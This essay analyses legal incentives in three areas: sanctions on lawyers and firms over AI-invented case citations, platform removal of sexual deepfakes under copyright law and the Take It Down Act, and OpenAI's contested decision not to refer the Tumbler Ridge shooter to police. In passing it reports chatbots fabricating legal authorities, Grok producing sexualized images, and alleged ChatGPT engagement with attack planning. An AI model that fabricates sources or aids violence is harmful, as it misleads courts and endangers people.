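|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, June 2023 | Two, sharing a $5,000 penalty with the firm | Jointly liable |
| *Johnson v. Dunn*, July 2025 | The partner who used ChatGPT, the lawyer who signed and the group's leader | Released |
| *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, December 2025 | The lead lawyer, who signed, $10,000 | $49,500 |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon), December 2025 and March 2026 | Two, $110,204 in total | None |
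| Sixth Circuit appeals, March 2026 | Two, more than $100,000 in total | None |

The figures for the Chicago case come from ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*. In the Oregon case, a family dispute over a winery, Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* lists a $15,500 fine and about $94,700 of the other side's legal fees. Stephen Brigandi, the main lawyer, owes most of the total. His local colleague, Tim Murphy, owes about $14,000 even though he says he did not write, review or sign the briefs, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* reports the Sixth Circuit total, while ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, reports a $30,000 fine. The six-figure total presumably includes the other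 side's costs.

Severe penalties have not become the norm. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in November 2026 a Delaware judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers but spared a third, who had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. Some penalties, however, are now harsher than a fine. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a lawyer who was suspended for three months and, along with the firm, had to leave the case.

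Butler Snow was released partly because Cranford had put the invented citations in a filing about the exchange of evidence, which Rule 11 of the federal civil rules doesn't cover. Under that rule, a lawyer who files a document vouches, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments. If the lawyer breaks the rule, the judge must hold the firm jointly responsible unless the circumstances are exceptional. Manasco instead used the court's inherent power over lawyers, which requires bad faith or something equivalent, and so had to decide whether the firm itself had acted that way. If the same five citations had appeared in a motion that Rule 11 covers, the judge would have started by presuming that Butler Snow shared the blame.

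### The duty to check and the duty to supervise

The American Bar Association writes model rules of conduct that most states have adapted. Its Formal Opinion 512, of July 2024, applies them to generative AI. Lawyers who submit a tool's output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" could breach their duty of competence, according to the opinion as quoted by Vaquill, a legal technology vendor. The model rules also require a firm's managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that its lawyers behave properly. Under the opinion, this means managers must set clear policies on AI and train staff to follow them.

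What counts as "appropriate" is debatable for a contract summary or a research memo, but the standard for citations is clear. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina called the answer "straightforward" and held the lawyer responsible for every authority in his brief, however it got there.

It is less clear when a bar authority can act. Alabama's rule on candor forbids only knowingly false statements, and Judge Manasco declined to extend it to lawyers who had not checked their citations. According to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the judge in the New York case *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect* described troubling lapses and explained the duties of supervisors and firms, but concluded that no disciplinary investigation was warranted.

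### What firms did

In June 2023, the month of the *Mata* ruling, Butler Snow warned all its lawyers that chatbots could produce convincing falsehoods. It required them to get written permission from a practice group leader before using one for research, and to check the results fully. In January 2025 it gave them an approved tool, Westlaw's CoCounsel, with a similar rule about checking its results.

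Fear of liability is a reasonable explanation for the policy, since no court had yet punished the firm, but news coverage of *Mata* would have alarmed clients too. After the scandal, Butler Snow promised more training and a check of every citation before filing. It also paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to examine its lawyers' earlier work. Twenty-eight Morgan Lewis lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no more fakes.

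According to Klemchuk, before its own scandal over false citations, Goldberg Segalla stopped requiring approval from its IT department and leadership for AI use in briefs and asked only that lawyers "meticulously" review the output. On that account, Malaty broke the firm's rules by not checking the output. HeplerBroom's *Fake Law, Real Trouble* says instead that she lost her job because the firm's policy at the time prohibited using AI. The firm soon parted with her, and opposing lawyers then found more false citations in its filings, according to Above the Law's *Biglaw AI Apocalypse Brews As One Fake Case Turns Into Litany* (2025).

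Judges have started to prescribe internal controls themselves. A Maine judge ordered a lawyer to take a course on AI and create "clear procedures" at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). A Kansas judge fined three lawyers between $3,000 and $5,000 each and made one of them file a description of his firm's procedures, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026).

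Warnings alone seem to do little to prevent invented citations. Lawyers at both Butler Snow and Goldberg Segalla, including Malaty, had published articles on the dangers of AI. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a sanctioned lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. After being told that his quotations did not exist, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases. The judge fined him $2,500 but did not penalize the firm, which had a policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

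### Did the penalties work?

Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, counts rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. His database held 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 1,455 by 17 May 2026. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). About two-thirds of the cases come from the United States, where court records are easiest to search, and many involve people representing themselves.

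The total is still rising, but more slowly. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. Part of this decline is only apparent, because he finds many rulings late. Vaquill saw 2,184 cases on Charlotin's list on 10 October, and Charlotin added 150 in the next six weeks. At least 33 of those must have been older rulings, since only 117 date from the fourth quarter. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow as he finds more. British cases show no decline. A barrister's list of suspected and confirmed cases grew from 76 in early September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 by late October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

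Fines may have prevented many errors that nobody can count. Lawyers were using AI much more each year, and if AI use triples while the share of careless users halves, the number of cases still rises by half. Manasco was therefore wrong to reason that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, "there would not be so many cases to cite".

The recent decline is equally weak evidence that harsher penalties work. It began around the time of the Chicago and Oregon rulings, but Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. Губайловский's Russian news article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* reports a Stanford study in which the newest models almost never invented references. Charlotin's database offers a way to separate the two explanations because it records whether the offender was a lawyer or a self-represented litigant. Both groups have access to better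 chatbots, but only lawyers can lose a license or a job over invented citations, so if penalties matter, lawyers' cases should fall faster.

Scientific papers offer another comparison, because researchers who cite nonexistent articles seldom face anything like a court sanction. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented ones. If a repeat of the study for 2026 found that invented references had fallen as steeply as they did in the courts, better models would probably explain both declines.

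Even if lawyers did cite fewer nonexistent cases, they could still make the subtler error that Brinsa describes, citing a real case that does not support their argument. Software can confirm in seconds that a case exists, but somebody has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument.

### Do bans push AI use out of sight?

Nobody in Lunsford's group requested approval under Butler Snow's rule. Yet Reeves had used various AI products since about March 2024, first for diets and college research and then for work, such as background on a witness. He knew about the rule and broke it. Lunsford could have wrongly taken the lack of requests to mean that nobody was using ChatGPT. One partner's conduct cannot show how common hidden use is. The ABA's 2024 technology survey, which Vaquill cites, found that 30 percent of respondents used AI, but that figure does not separate permitted use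 from forbidden use.

A ban can still backfire if lawyers use AI secretly, because nobody knows which briefs most need checking. Suppose a firm files 1,000 briefs a year, and 5 percent of those written with AI contain a fake case. If the firm allows AI, lawyers use it openly on 400 briefs, 20 of them contain fakes, and a colleague who checks AI-assisted briefs catches 19. If the firm bans AI, lawyers use it secretly on 100 briefs, and all five that contain fakes reach a court. The ban does better only if it cuts secret use below 20 briefs. The firm can avoid this problem by checking every citation in every brief, as Butler Snow now promises to do, whether or not anyone admits to using AI.

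### Why a firm might still not check

Fines on individuals give a firm little financial reason to pay for such checks, and fines on firms give it only slightly more. If a firm has a 1 percent chance each year of a $50,000 penalty, its expected cost is $500 a year, far less than a part-time checker's salary. The true chance may be lower. The United States has more than a million lawyers, and Charlotin's database listed only 1,492 American cases in October 2026, including those of people without lawyers. He told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". He has developed software for detecting fake citations, so he has no commercial reason to understate the problem.

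Firms have more to lose from clients than from fines, but clients don't always leave. The Alabama attorney general's office told Manasco that Lunsford remained its "counsel of choice", and she complained that penalties have little effect when a client keeps the lawyer. A malpractice suit is a bigger threat. The Oregon judge permanently dismissed a $12 million claim. He thought that client was partly to blame for the AI errors, but a blameless client could sue the lawyers for the loss if the claim would have succeeded.

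Judges who spare firms that have policies are applying something close to Arlen and Kraakman's remedy, under which a firm is liable only if it failed to monitor properly. The weakness of this approach is that judges may accept too little as proper monitoring. Butler Snow's approval rule impressed Manasco, but no one at the firm had checked whether lawyers were obeying it, and the check that would have caught all five citations came only afterward. If an email and a training session are enough to protect a firm, it has a reason to do no more than that.

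Courts give firms a stronger reason to investigate after someone, usually the opposing lawyers, has caught the first invented citation. In the Chicago case, the judge said that the most serious misconduct came after the lawyers had time to find and disclose all their errors. A firm with more than 1,600 lawyers paid over $50,000 in the other side's fees after one of its lawyers falsely denied that AI had helped write a motion, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog. By contrast, WSBA's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) cites an Oregon case as a sign that a forthright firm may escape sanctions.

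## Sexual deepfakes on platforms and the law of takedown

A social network that leaves a sexual deepfake online seldom has to fear a lawsuit from the person depicted, because Section 230 usually protects it. But Section 230 does not cover copyright, so the network could face an expensive suit if it ignores a complaint from the picture's copyright owner. Researchers at the University of Michigan used this difference to test whether legal risk affects how quickly a platform takes down nude pictures.

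### Fifty fake pictures on X

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, used an AI model to make nude pictures of five women who do not exist. They checked with facial recognition and reverse image searches that none resembled a real person. They opened ten accounts on X and posted all five pictures from each, for a total of 50 posts. At least ten days later, they reported the posts from five accounts through X's form for nonconsensual nudity, posing as the women in the pictures. A week after that, they reported the posts from the other five accounts through X's copyright form.

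X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, the first after about 13. It removed none of the 25 reported as nonconsensual nudity in the three weeks that the researchers watched. X temporarily suspended the five accounts accused of infringing copyright, but it neither suspended nor notified the five accused of posting nonconsensual nudity, although its policy called for immediate and permanent suspension.

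X removed all the copies of the same woman's picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 reports were not independent tests. But even if each woman is counted only once, a split of five out of five against none out of five would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

The two groups of reports differed in more than their legal backing. Only the nudity form asked for official identification. An invented woman has no genuine identification, so a real victim might have fared better. The copyright complaints were also longer, because X had answered a brief one in a trial run by asking for more information. That answer weakens the objection about identification, since X could also have asked for more information about the nudity reports instead of leaving them unanswered.

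The audit covered one platform in 2024, under an owner, Elon Musk, who had relaxed its moderation. The posts averaged only eight views each, so the results might not apply to a picture that is spreading fast. With those limits, the experiment is better evidence about liability than most of what exists for schools and employers, because the pictures were identical and the researchers decided which complaint each one received. "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't," the lead author, Qiwei Li, said in Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*

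The researchers who ran the audit probably had no copyright to enforce, because American law does not protect pictures made entirely by AI. Their complaints came from fictitious people at randomly chosen addresses, and X acted on every one. Removal would have been right if the women had been real, but X's speed suggests that it checked whether the complaints were complete and not whether they were true.

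### How copyright takedown works

US copyright owners can win up to $150,000 for each work that somebody willfully infringes, which could ruin a website with millions of users. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives hosts a safe harbor from these damages if they close the accounts of repeat infringers and follow a procedure called notice and takedown:

1. The owner sends a notice that identifies the work and the post, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized.
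2. The host promptly removes the post and tells the user.
3. The user can send a counter-notice stating that the removal was a mistake.
4. The host restores the post after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner has gone to court.

A host that follows these steps is protected from liability to both the owner and the user. The law does not force a host to remove anything, but one that ignores a valid notice loses the safe harbor and has to defend itself under ordinary copyright law.

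Some victims of nonconsensual intimate imagery have used the copyright takedown procedure because it worked when nothing else did, but it suits them badly. The photographer owns the copyright, so victims can use the procedure to remove a selfie but usually not a picture that a former partner took. X also passes the complainant's name and street address to the user who posted the picture, who may be a stalker.

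### Complaints that nobody checked

Researchers began sending hosts baseless complaints soon after notice and takedown spread. For *How 'Liberty' Disappeared from Cyberspace* (2004), Christian Ahlert, Chris Marsden and Chester Yung posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) and complained that it infringed copyright. A British internet provider removed it almost at once, while an American one asked for a more formal notice. In the same year, Sjoera Nas of Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, repeated the test with a text by the nineteenth-century author Multatuli, and seven of ten Dutch providers took it down.

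These tests were tiny, and most of the providers were small. The largest study of real complaints is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield. They examined a random sample drawn from more than 108 million requests, most of which had gone to Google's web search over six months. About 4 percent named a work that clearly did not match the targeted page, and nearly 30 percent were of questionable validity. In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, which came mostly from individuals and small businesses, about 70 percent looked questionable, although many of those came from one complainant.

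Questionable requests do not always lead to wrongful removals, since Google rejects some requests and a badly drafted one may still concern real piracy. But hosts told the researchers that they sometimes removed material they doubted was infringing, because they could lose the safe harbor by refusing. Users rarely sent counter-notices. Some did not understand the procedure, and others feared being sued.

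The penalty for false complaints does little to discourage them, because the person whose post was removed has to prove that the sender knowingly misrepresented the facts. Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song, and YouTube removed it in 2007 after a complaint from Universal Music. She got it restored within weeks through a counter-notice, but her lawsuit over the complaint was not settled until 2018.

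Copyright takedown therefore had both effects that the threshold formula predicts when only one kind of mistake is expensive. Hosts removed real infringements quickly, but they also removed material they had no good reason to think illegal.

### Why Congress protected moderation

Before 1996, American courts asked whether an online service was more like a bookstore or a newspaper. A bookstore is liable for a defamatory book only if it knows, or should know, what the book contains, while a newspaper is liable for whatever it prints. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York treated CompuServe as a bookstore. CompuServe carried a daily newsletter about journalism without reviewing it, and the court rejected the claim because the company had no reason to know of the alleged defamation.

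*Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) arose after an anonymous user of Prodigy's financial bulletin board accused a brokerage firm of fraud. The firm's leaders later pleaded guilty to fraud. Prodigy advertised itself as a family service, published content guidelines, screened posts for offensive language and appointed "board leaders" who could delete them. A New York state judge ruled that this control made Prodigy a publisher, and so potentially liable for posts it had never read.

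Together the two decisions gave services an incentive not to moderate, and Congress passed Section 230 to remove it. A service that removed 95 of 100 offensive posts could be liable for the five it missed, while a service that removed none could defend itself by saying it hadn't reviewed any of them.

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred a claim against a service that had been slow to act on repeated complaints. Kenneth Zeran had complained to America Online about hoax advertisements that listed his phone number and offered T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing, and he sued over the delay in removing them. The court reasoned that if services could be held liable for ignoring complaints but not for removing posts, they would remove whatever anybody complained about.

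Section 230 thus removed the legal penalty for moderating but gave platforms no legal incentive to do it. They still had other motives, such as advertisers' preferences, reputation and conscience, but X's treatment of the 25 nudity reports suggests how weak these can be. In 2018 Congress narrowed Section 230's protection in sex trafficking cases through a law known as FOSTA, but until 2025 no federal law required platforms to remove intimate pictures of adults.

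### The Take It Down Act

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. Platforms' duty to remove such images took effect on 19 May 2026. It applies to public websites and apps that mainly host users' content or regularly publish nonconsensual intimate imagery. Email services, internet providers and sites that mostly choose their own content are exempt, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act’s Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* (2026).

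According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a valid request needs a signature, enough information to find the picture, a brief statement of good-faith belief that the person depicted did not consent, and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The duty to remove copies addresses a problem Li and colleagues had found in a trial run, when X removed the picture they reported but left duplicates online, even on the same account.

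The new procedure resembles copyright takedown but leaves out most of the protection for the person who posted the material.

| | Copyright takedown | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Prompt removal | 48 hours |
| Who can act against the platform | The copyright owner | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| Cost of ignoring a valid request | Loss of the safe harbor, and possibly damages | Up to $53,088 per violation |
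| User's right to respond | Counter-notice, then restoration unless the owner sues | None required |
| Penalty for a knowingly false request | Damages | None |
| Protection for a mistaken removal | Yes, if the host honors counter-notices | Yes, if the platform acted in good faith |

The protection for good-faith removal probably changes less than it appears to, since users who sue over deleted posts already nearly always lose. The Act mainly increased platforms' liability for ignoring a victim, while their liability for wrongly removing a post stayed close to zero. The threshold formula therefore predicts that platforms will start removing pictures on much weaker evidence.

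### Will platforms remove everything?

Pfefferkorn, one of the Stanford researchers who interviewed educators about "nudify" apps, told Indicator, which covers online deception, that the short deadline, large fines and immunity create a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She worries about false requests against trans people, sex workers who consented to their pictures, and political speech. Trump gave critics some support for their concerns when he told Congress that he would use the law for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

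Critics of the Act include the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a national helpline for victims of image abuse. It objected that the Act has no safeguards against false complaints and may leave people with no remedy when their lawful pictures are taken down. According to Harlan, Jo and Crockett in *Mapping the Burden*, it also objected to the exemption for sites that choose their own content.

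A rough calculation suggests that the critics are right about careful checking, but that removing everything is not the only alternative. Suppose a platform receives 100 requests, 80 genuine and 20 false. Handling a request without checking it costs $1, a careful check costs $10, and the platform loses $1 in business for each lawful picture it removes.

| Policy | Cost if the FTC penalizes 1 in 10,000 ignored genuine requests | Cost if it penalizes 1 in 100,000 |
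|---|---|---|
| Remove everything unchecked | $120 | $120 |
| Check every request | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Ignore every request | About $425 | About $42 |

The platform grants every removal request if it takes the threat of FTC penalties seriously, and otherwise ignores them all. Checking each request is the cheapest policy only if each wrongful removal costs the platform more than $45 and the FTC penalizes at least one in about 4,000 ignored requests. A right of appeal or a modest penalty for wrongful removals could meet the first condition, but the Act contains neither.

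Removing pictures on weak evidence may still be the right policy. If leaving a deepfake online does 19 times as much harm as taking a lawful picture down for a few days, a platform should remove anything with more than a 5 percent chance of being abuse. This threshold assumes that the platform restores lawful pictures. If the lack of an appeal makes a wrongful removal permanent and so four times as harmful, the threshold rises to about 17 percent. A counter-notice procedure would therefore strengthen the case for fast removal, because it would reduce the harm to people whose lawful pictures are taken down.

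The case for fast removal is strong. Li and colleagues cite research that online content peaks within about 30 hours, so a picture may do much of its damage before a 48-hour deadline. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* calls the Act a recipe for abuse but accepts that it could do a lot of good. Victims fear that an employer, a new partner or anyone else who searches for their name will find the pictures, and a duty to remove them and their copies could ease that fear. Meta supports the Act and told Indicator that it had complied for several months before the compliance deadline.

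Other supporters of regulation think the Act requires too little of platforms. Victims still have to find and report each new picture. AI makes this harder because it can produce many different pictures of one person, and platforms only have to remove identical copies of a reported picture. Harlan and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok, the chatbot built into X, generated 3 million sexualized images within days in late 2025. Many such pictures would fall outside the Act, since a fake bikini photo does not meet its definition of an intimate image.

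### What the FTC and the platforms have done

The FTC wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, X, Snapchat and TikTok, a week before the deadline. On 19 May it opened a website for complaints about platforms that miss the deadline or have no removal process (FTC, 2026). The next day it sent warnings to 12 "nudify" services that appeared to offer victims no way to request removal, according to a second FTC announcement. The FTC asked each service to contact it within 48 hours but said the letter was not a formal finding of a violation.

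The FTC has since focused on publicity. In September it asked the public to report slow platforms, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and it scheduled a session for librarians in December. By early December 2026, no FTC lawsuit or fine against a platform under the Act appears to have become public. Six months is a short time for a federal investigation, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that the FTC does not intend to bring any.

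Platforms nevertheless built the reporting forms. Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May for a way to report sexual deepfakes. By the deadline it had found one on every platform except Apple's App Store. X had added an option that names the Act, and Roblox, a gaming platform, said it would launch a removal tool on the day the duty began. Changes this close to the deadline are hard to explain by anything but the law, since years of intense publicity about deepfakes had not produced a common procedure.

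Indicator tested whether forms existed, not whether platforms removed pictures. Some of the forms were hard to use. Indicator found no way for somebody without an account to report a picture to Bluesky, although the FTC has told platforms in its guidance that the Act also protects non-users.

Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting process on seven platforms and found it burdensome. Most of the platforms kept a reported picture visible instead of removing it as a precaution, and sometimes a report hid the picture only from the person who had complained. These platforms do not seem to remove pictures without question. But the study examined the design of the reporting systems, so it cannot establish how long pictures stayed up or how many requests platforms refused.

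Lawyers are advising platforms to do more than the Act requires. Orrick recommends that they detect and block intimate images before anybody complains, because the 48-hour window is so short. It also suggests software that can recognize altered copies, although the Act covers only identical ones. These precautions resemble the extra scans that worried doctors order, but the person harmed may be a performer whose lawful pictures are removed. Arlen's problem of firms that prefer not to look should be milder here, because the 48-hour deadline runs from a victim's request, not from the platform's own discovery of a deepfake.

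Politics may weaken the Act's effect on some companies. Pfefferkorn expects platforms close to the Trump administration, particularly X, to face few consequences whatever they do, while more vulnerable platforms rush to make a visible effort to comply. If she is right, companies with the same legal duties will fear liability to different degrees. The best places to look would then be X for ignored requests and a company in dispute with the administration for excessive removals.

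### Sites that have little to lose

Fines matter less to websites that exist to share sexual deepfakes and may be anonymous or based abroad. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) tracked weekly activity on three such sites, the message board 4chan and two large unnamed sites, from November 2024 to September 2025. The House of Representatives passed the Act on 28 April 2025, and within a week MrDeepfakes, a notorious deepfake site, closed after losing a service provider.

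Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro estimated what would have happened otherwise by finding a mix of other pornography categories on each site that had normally risen and fallen with deepfake posts, then using that mix to predict the later level of deepfake activity. Actual activity stayed at or above the prediction on all three sites. Posts and requests increased, and they saw no sign that the sites were taking pictures down.

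They interpret this as activity moving from one site to another. Rapid improvement in AI tools could also explain it, since that would have increased deepfakes but not other pornography, with or without the Act. The rise on one of the unnamed sites began before either event, which fits this second explanation better. The study ended eight months before the removal duty took effect, so it tests whether the prospect of enforcement frightened these sites and their users, not whether the 48-hour rule works.

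Criminal law can reach some people whom fines do not. The Justice Department seized websites that had published deepfake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, 2026, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*). In September 2026, James Strahler received 15 years in prison in the first sentencing under the Act, for crimes that included real and AI-made sexual images and threats of violence (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). Neither measure helps when pictures pass through private groups or disappearing messages, as they did among the pupils in Lafourche Parish, because victims often cannot find a post to report.

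### The missing count of wrongful removals

No count of wrongful removals under the Act appears to be public, so the critics' main prediction remains untested. The Act does not require platforms to publish figures. Techdirt has asked them to report how many requests they receive, what share they reject, how long removal takes and how many pictures they later restore, and suggested the end of 2026 as a reasonable time to start.

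A platform that rejects almost no requests may be removing pictures without checking, or it may be receiving almost no false requests. If it restores few pictures, it may have made few mistakes, or its users may have had no way to appeal. To find out which, an independent reviewer would have to examine a random sample of requests, as Urban, Karaganis and Schofield did for copyright takedown requests.

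Repeating the Michigan audit would test whether legal risk leads X to remove reported nudity. Researchers could post new pictures of invented people on X and report some through the Take It Down form and others through the copyright form. If X now removed both groups within 48 hours, legal risk would be the most likely reason, because the threat of a penalty is the main thing that has changed for nudity reports. If X still ignored the nudity reports, the most likely explanation would be that it does not expect the FTC to act. Researchers could also add a third group with plainly false requests from the supposed victims, to measure how often X removes pictures it should leave up.

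## OpenAI and reports to the police after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A platform can deal with a sexual deepfake by deleting it, but closing the account of a user who seems to be planning a killing leaves the danger in place. The company may therefore also consider a referral, which is a report about a user that it makes to the police on its own initiative. A referral can save lives, but it also gives a user's private conversations to police, who can arrest that user. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, decided against a referral in June 2025 and now faces dozens of lawsuits over that decision.

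### From the ban to the lawsuits

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Employees reviewed the account and closed it but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after her name became public.

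On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed six people at a school, five of them children, and wounded about 25 others before killing herself. Eleven days later the June ban was in the news, including in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Canadian ministers met OpenAI on February 24. In a letter on February 26, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible and would refer the same account if the company found it today.

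The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old with a catastrophic brain injury from the shooting, filed the first lawsuit against OpenAI on March 9 in British Columbia, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). In April, seven families, including Gebala's, sued in the United States. Thirty people who had been at the school, including pupils, teachers and a principal, sued on September 2, according to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. The province sued on September 21.

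OpenAI has admitted that it considered calling the police. Most of the rest is in dispute, and no court has yet tested either account.

| Question | What plaintiffs allege | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| What did the reviewers think in June 2025? | About a dozen employees saw an imminent risk of serious harm and suggested calling the police | They did not find planning that met the threshold for a referral |
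| Who decided against a referral? | Leaders overruled the safety team. The September suits blame the department of Chris Lehane, who runs public relations and policy | Lehane had no part in the decision, and publicity and politics played no role |
| How did ChatGPT respond to her? | It engaged with her plans and acted as a confidante and ally | It refused more than 1,800 requests and recommended professional help more than 500 times |

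The claim about a dozen employees comes from the Gebala family's first complaint, as Courthouse News' *Family claims OpenAI ignored warning signs ahead of Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* describes it. A later complaint alleges that leaders rejected two separate recommendations, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*. The conversations may settle some of this. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the quoted passages secret, except for weapons instructions and references to third parties, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The two sides are still arguing over whether to publish the complete logs.

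### Did fear of lawsuits shape the decisions?

The plaintiffs say OpenAI did not alert the police in June 2025 because it was worried about publicity. OpenAI says its reviewers applied a standard meant to protect users' privacy as well as the public. Neither side says the company was afraid of being sued.

OpenAI's test of imminent and credible risk may still be based partly on the law, because it resembles an exception in the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy statute. The Act limits when companies that carry people's messages may disclose them, but allows disclosure when a company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it without delay. A company worried about breaking privacy law might well copy that exception, but so might one that simply wanted to intrude on users as little as possible. Corley has since found that OpenAI had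 not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

The looser criteria are even harder to attribute to these lawsuits. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts to refine them "several months ago", which would put that work before the shooting, and so before the first suit over it. She gave no exact date, and OpenAI had an interest in telling angry ministers that it had already improved. But it had earlier reasons to act. Reporters had linked ChatGPT to violent incidents, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut, and around that time OpenAI said its reviewers could report people who posed an imminent threat, according to Gizmodo. Families had also been suing it over suicides since August 2025, so it had reason to think about liability before the Tumbler Ridge suits.

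Government pressure best explains the promises in OpenAI's February letter. The company offered Canadian police a direct contact and promised to get better at catching banned users who return. It made these promises two days after the meeting with ministers and 11 days before the first lawsuit. The justice minister had threatened legislation unless the company changed quickly, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

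A company that cared only about lawsuits would probably not have written that letter. By telling a government that it would now report the account, OpenAI made it easier to argue that it should have done so at the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further in a local newspaper, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's law stops courts from treating an apology as an admission of fault, but California's protects expressions of sympathy and not admissions. OpenAI's lawyers must have expected a suit by then, so the letter and the apology suggest that the company cared more about public and political anger than about its legal position.

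### From Tarasoff to ChatGPT

Under American law, people generally have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who questioned him, found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and he killed her.

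The court in *Tarasoff* held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger to a reasonably identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. According to *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026), 29 states now impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 more permit therapists to break confidentiality, and four have no rule. In California, a therapist can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

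OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn the police. According to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, it made the argument weeks before the court released a less redacted version on December 7. It told the court that it is not like a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. The comparison is weak for the plaintiffs because OpenAI's reviewers were not treating Van Rootselaar, and it is unclear whether she named anyone she meant to attack. The second point matters in California, where the state's Supreme Court rejected a claim in 1980 against a county that had released a young offender who had threatened to kill some child in his neighborhood, and then did, because he had not said which child.

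Lior, a law professor, still thinks courts should recognize a narrow duty. Technology companies have made weaker promises of confidentiality than therapists, who must break a strong one to warn anyone. She considers the OpenAI case relatively straightforward because software had flagged the conversations and people had read them. She concedes that even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and that a broad duty could lead companies to watch their users more closely or to stop monitoring them to avoid knowing about threats. Arlen makes the same argument about firms that stop monitoring their employees, but Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as an excuse.

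The ruling could greatly change how readily companies report users to the police. As a rough calculation, suppose a report costs a company $2,500 in staff time and possible claims by the reported user. If failing to report an attacker would cost it only $1 million in legal fees, a company that considered only these costs would report anyone with more than a 1 in 400 chance of attacking. If victims could win $50 million, it would report anyone with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance.

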